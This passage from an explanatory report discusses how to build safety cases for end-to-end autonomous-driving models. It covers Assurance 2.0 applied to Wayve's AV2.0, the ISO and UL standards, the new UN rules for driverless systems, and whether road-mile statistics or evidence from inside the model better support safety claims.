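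That is why the team in this example deleted tokens instead. The deletions show that the comparison between radar and tokens works, but the team made them in ordinary merges, where the radar has a clear view. Real misses may happen in conditions that also affect the radar. Searching fleet recordings for radar echoes without a matching token finds only the misses that the radar caught, so the team needs a third reference, such as lidar on its test cars.

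The branch can also fail if its claims don't fit together. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium that publishes guidelines for safety-related software, warns that meeting every sub-claim doesn't necessarily establish the top claim, because one party may have made wrong assumptions about another's work. Suppose the monitor team's tests accept any alarm within a second after the merge, while the track team's tests trigger the fallback at the merge. Both teams could pass their tests, but on the road, a one-second wait for the alarm and half a second for the brakes would leave a gap of 15 metres, below the 17-metre minimum.

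### Assurance 2.0 and Wayve's driving model

Assurance 2.0 is a newer way of writing safety cases that adds *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim. The developer must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A defeater for claim 3 would be that the planner brakes because of the BEV grid, not the token.

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AV2.0, an end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve, where one of them works. They divide the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into three phases: requirements, testing and operation after release. These phases contain 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, the safety case must cover people, tools, methods, materials and the organisation, and how the developer checked each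 of these five, which makes at least 150 smaller cases.

The framework needs 15 worksheets, and the case study presents three. One covers requirements documents, with audit reports as evidence. Another covers the test staff and includes a check of their qualifications, with their résumés as evidence. The third covers methods used after release, including fleet monitoring and incident analysis, for which STPA is one option. None of the three covers what the network's features contain or whether its planner relies on them.

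The framework is good at exposing missing documentation, such as a record of who tested the car, which a regulator needs. But a team could complete all three worksheets without learning whether the model brakes for a merging van. The worksheet template also has no column for defeaters, the main advance of Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues place component development, which would include training the network, in the requirements phase, so the stage where most of UniSTPA's causes arise has no separate branch.

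### What the standards ask for

ISO sells its standards instead of publishing them openly, so this account relies on papers by people who work with them. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Document | Main subject | What it asks about a model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions | Nothing specific to a trained network; it covers the conventional parts around one |
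| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault | Performance limitations and the conditions that trigger them, tested mostly through scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI in road vehicles | Data, model design and the root causes of errors |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 | Safety documents and validation for AI as a software component |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | An argument about machine learning, with evidence the developer chooses |

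ISO/PAS 8800 requires the most from inside the model. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), it covers the trained model and the AI system that contains it, while ISO 26262 covers conventional components, even those within the AI system. When a test reveals an error, engineers look for its root cause in the safety requirements, the data or the model's design.

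Skoglund and colleagues list explainability techniques, statistical testing and robustness testing among suitable test methods. A token-replacement test could therefore count as evidence, but so could a set of tests that doesn't examine the model's internals. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, note that ISO/PAS 8800 sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. This leaves room for new methods, but it also lets two companies follow the same document while knowing very different amounts about their models.

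Skoglund and colleagues write that engineers can't find out whether an AI model meets its safety requirements by inspecting it or using formal methods. That is fair for a full driving model but too strong for very small networks, one of which Prebet and colleagues searched exhaustively. The usual remedy is to add a simpler monitor, as Skoglund and colleagues do for a network that estimates a battery's charge. They warn that the network itself must still meet some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can catch all of its failures. In the merge branch, the radar check doesn't catch a planner that has the right token but still holds its speed, so the model itself has to satisfy claim 3.

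UL 4600, an American standard, lists topics that a safety case must address, including perception, machine learning, prediction and planning. These topics suit a modular model, but the developer of a monolithic model has to address prediction without a prediction module to test.

### Components rated non-critical

ISO 26262 also affects which parts receive a safety analysis. Analysts rate each hazardous malfunction by how severe the harm could be (S), how often the car is in the relevant situation (E) and how easily the driver could prevent the harm (C). Together, the three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, or "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough.

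*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) objects that companies often exclude AI components rated QM from further analysis. Its example is a Level 2 function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on highways that an AI component judges suitable. If the component wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering.

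The analysis under ISO 26262 rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. But the severity was S2 (severe injuries) and the controllability was C2 (an ordinary driver can usually prevent the harm). ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk for a hazard with those ratings. The two results are compatible because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and here the component works as built but misjudges the road.

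The example shows only that such a case can exist. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, assume that the remaining risk is too high and did not measure how often the component misjudges a road. The QM rating also applies only when exposure is low. In their own table, a hazard rated S2 and C2 gets level A at medium exposure and level B at high exposure.

Their conclusion applies even more strongly to jointly trained models, where a seemingly unimportant part can shape the features that every other part uses, as occupancy prediction did in PARA-Drive. A team that exempted such a part because the car can drive without it would overlook its effect on the plan.

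### The United Nations rules

The UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries belong to two different agreements.

UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it and recognise one another's vehicle approvals, but it isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries in a separate agreement, including the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that this regulation has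 no force in a country unless that country chooses to put it into national law. NHTSA is also updating its own voluntary guidance.

Both texts require a safety case. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that the global regulation sets no single performance figure that a car must reach. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An approval authority therefore has to judge the quality of an argument, which is difficult if nobody has agreed what evidence about a neural network should look like.

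The adopted rules seem to contain nothing specific to end-to-end models. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the issues these models raise, consider specific requirements and then amend the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan is concerned that outsiders can't see how the model decides, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Under the drafting group's mandate, final drafts of the next amendments are expected by January 2029, so binding requirements for end-to-end models could be years away.

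Guidance may arrive sooner, because a UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles. The April draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) names end-to-end systems and sorts the risks by stage of development, much as UniSTPA does. In 2024, WP.29 recommended that software updates from AI should not significantly change approved functions without recertification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). Retraining an end-to-end model can change all of its functions at once, so whether a retrained model needs recertification would depend on what an authority counts as significant.

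### Road miles or evidence from inside

One position is that evidence about behaviour is enough, because a crash does the same harm whatever failed inside the model, and the same tests can compare models of any design. Approval practice tends towards this view. According to recitals published on EUR-Lex, the EU's assessment of fully automated vehicles relies heavily on traffic scenarios. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the UN rules a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology, and expects the real test to be experience on the road.

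The opposing position is that testing can't cover rare failures, so a safety case needs evidence about how the model reaches its decisions. The statistical reason is simple. If deaths occur independently at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *r*, a manufacturer needs

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

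miles without a death. For one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average for human drivers, that means 300 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need five and a half years. A single death raises the requirement to about 470 million miles. If the model is really 20% safer than this rate, showing that it beats the rate takes more than 5 billion miles. Strictly, the count also starts again whenever the team retrains the model.

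Supporters of behavioural evidence can reply that near misses are far more common than deaths. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of such indicators on recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision with 0.832. These indicators can reveal within weeks that a model is getting worse. They don't measure its fatality rate, because a model could keep a generous distance nearly all the time and still completely fail to detect one van in a million.

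Internal evidence can show why a model passed a test. Suppose a model brakes in all 1,000 simulated merges, but only because it responds to the same dark shadow under every simulated van. Replacing the van's token would leave the braking unchanged, so the team would know the result might not carry over to real vans. The team can also repeat the token replacement in simulation after each round of training, without waiting for millions of miles of driving.

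However, internal tests cover only the failures that somebody thought of. The merge branch contains no evidence about a mattress in the lane, for example, and combining many such branches can't establish a fatality rate, because nobody can prove that the list of hazards is complete. The only direct test of whether internal features add value also found no clear gain. Internal evidence therefore can't replace road miles. It is most useful for the specific claims that depend on it, such as claims 2 and 3 in the merge branch, where testing the car's behaviour alone wouldn't show why it succeeded.

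The case for internal evidence is stronger after a crash. The UN rules require cars to store safety-relevant data about the driving system's performance, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. If that record included the decoded boxes, planned waypoints and radar readings, investigators could check whether the model had placed the van in the lane before planning to keep its speed. That would address part of Japan's concern about root causes, even if the same signals were too unreliable to have prevented the crash.
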